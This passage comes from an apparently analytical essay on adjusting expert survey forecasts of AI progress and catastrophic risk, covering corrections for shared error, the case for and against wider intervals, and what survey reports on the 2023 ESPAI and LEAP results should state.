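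A shift makes sense when the cause is known and still present, or when the record is long and consistent. LEAP's outdated baseline for AI-assisted work hours is an example of a known cause, and the team could measure its effect by asking some of the experts again with the right figure. Where there is only a record, the shift should usually be smaller than the average past error. Let the shared error consist of a lasting lean with standard deviation $v$ and a part that changes from question to question with standard deviation $u$. After $k$ independent questions with an average error of $M$, the best estimate of the lasting lean is

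$$M \times \frac{v^2}{v^2 + u^2/k}.$$

With $v = 0.5$ and $u = 1$, one question justifies correcting for 20% of the error, three questions justify correcting for 43%, and 38 questions justify correcting for 90%.

### Past underestimates of AI progress

The resolved AI forecasts probably contain only two or three independent surprises, because the same advances affected results on many of the tests. If there were three, and forecasters underestimated progress by an average of 1 in log-odds, the formula gives an upward correction of 0.43 in log-odds to their next forecasts of progress. This would raise a panel's 25% chance of rapid progress to 34%.

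How much a correction for pace changes the risk estimate depends on how much more dangerous rapid progress is than slow progress. In the earlier calculation from LEAP's medians for 2100 (2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid), raising the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 34% raises the overall risk from 4.0% to 4.7%. Even if rapid progress were certain, the overall risk would be 10%. The correction therefore can't justify an estimate of 20% or 30% unless the experts have also underestimated how dangerous rapid progress would be.

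*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. This finding is about disagreement over economic growth, which may not resemble error in forecasts of catastrophe. But if the two have a similar structure, most of the possible error in forecasts of catastrophe comes from beliefs about what AI would do, which test scores can't check. That would fit the XPT's results so far, in which short-term accuracy had no clear connection with long-term risk estimates.

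Forecasters may also have corrected part of the error themselves. Between LEAP's first and eighth surveys, the share of experts whose most likely outcome for 2040 was that AI would be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Applying the full old error to their new forecasts would count some of the same evidence twice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent move toward earlier dates in expert surveys, which would strengthen the case for a shift. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the ESPAI's dates either hardly changed or moved later.

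On this evidence, the past misses justify raising forecasts of AI progress moderately, raising estimates of risk slightly, and putting wide intervals around both.

### Objections to widening

Whether a range of 0.7% to 27% is useful depends on the decision. It supports taking a precaution that is worthwhile at any risk above 0.5%, because the whole range is above that threshold. If a precaution is worthwhile only above 10%, the narrow interval of 4.6% to 5.5% would wrongly seem to rule it out, whereas the model with $t = 1$ leaves a 23% chance that the right estimate is above 10%. Widening can even change the choice: if the threshold is 6%, a decision-maker would reject the precaution based on a single estimate of 5% but take it based on the 7.3% that allows for shared error.

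Gelman similarly notes that a polling error of a few points matters a lot in a close election, but much less when polls show that two-thirds of Americans support legalizing marijuana and the true figure might be 60% or 70%. *Bounding MrP* adds that sometimes only one end of a range matters, because it describes the worst case for a policy. The objection is stronger against an interval like 6% to 91%, which doesn't help anyone who needs to know what most researchers think. That person has to make an assumption about non-respondents, and the bounds at least make that assumption visible.

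The choice of $t$ rests partly on judgment, but leaving it out means assuming $t = 0$, and the gaps between panels and between wordings are strong evidence against that. An analyst can also report how large $t$ would have to be before a conclusion failed, so that readers who disagree about $t$ can see which claims they would have to give up. With a pooled estimate of 5%, the 95% interval stays above 1% until $t$ reaches 0.84, but it stays below 10% only until $t$ reaches 0.38.

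I find no equally easy reply to the worry that widening can hide a preferred conclusion.

 

Raising $t$ from 1 to 2 increases the single probability from 7.3% to 13.4%, so an analyst who wants to sound an alarm can choose the larger value and still appear modest. Another analyst could use the wider interval that results to stress that the risk may be as low as 0.1%. Forecasters also have personal reasons to choose a convenient width. Gelman notes that a vague forecast is uninformative, but that a precise one is embarrassing if it turns out wrong.

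Analysts can make the widening harder to abuse by choosing $t$ before they see the answers and using the same value for every panel that answers the same question. They can also publish the pooled estimate next to the widened one and argue for any shift in the estimate separately, so that nobody can present a shift as mere caution. Motivated judgment can still influence the choice of $t$.

### What a survey report should state

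A report should separate the quantities that readers tend to confuse. Murphy and colleagues already do much of this by distinguishing disagreement from individual uncertainty. Adamczewski recommends giving at least two points on a forecast of dates, such as the years by which the chance reaches 20% and 80%, instead of only the year for 50%. He also suggests showing how far experts disagree. For automation by 2103, the middle half of the experts' forecasts ran from 25% to 100%.

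Neither practice accounts for shared error, so a report needs a separate line for it. The table gives an example of a fuller statement for the 2023 ESPAI question about extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Population and response | Recent authors at six AI venues; 15% response rate; 1,321 answers to this question |
| Typical answer and spread | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; 47% of respondents gave at least 10% |
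| Sampling error | About 1.2 points either side of the mean |
| Effect of wording | Median 10% in a version about losing control of AI |
| Non-response | Share giving at least 10%: 7% to 92% with no assumptions; 39% to 55% if non-respondents differ by at most 10 points |
| Shared error | 0.7% to 27% around the median with $t = 1$, a value chosen by judgment |
| Shift for past errors | None |

The report should also include the exact wording of the questions. LEAP's report does, so readers could catch the mistaken claim about a 23% chance.

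Finally, a report can list the questions whose outcomes would justify changing $t$ or its estimates. In LEAP's ninth survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median member of the public gave 35%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts see a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Together, these figures imply a roughly 15% chance by 2031. One outcome can't show whether 15% was right, but a series of such questions would provide evidence about actual harm, which test scores don't measure.
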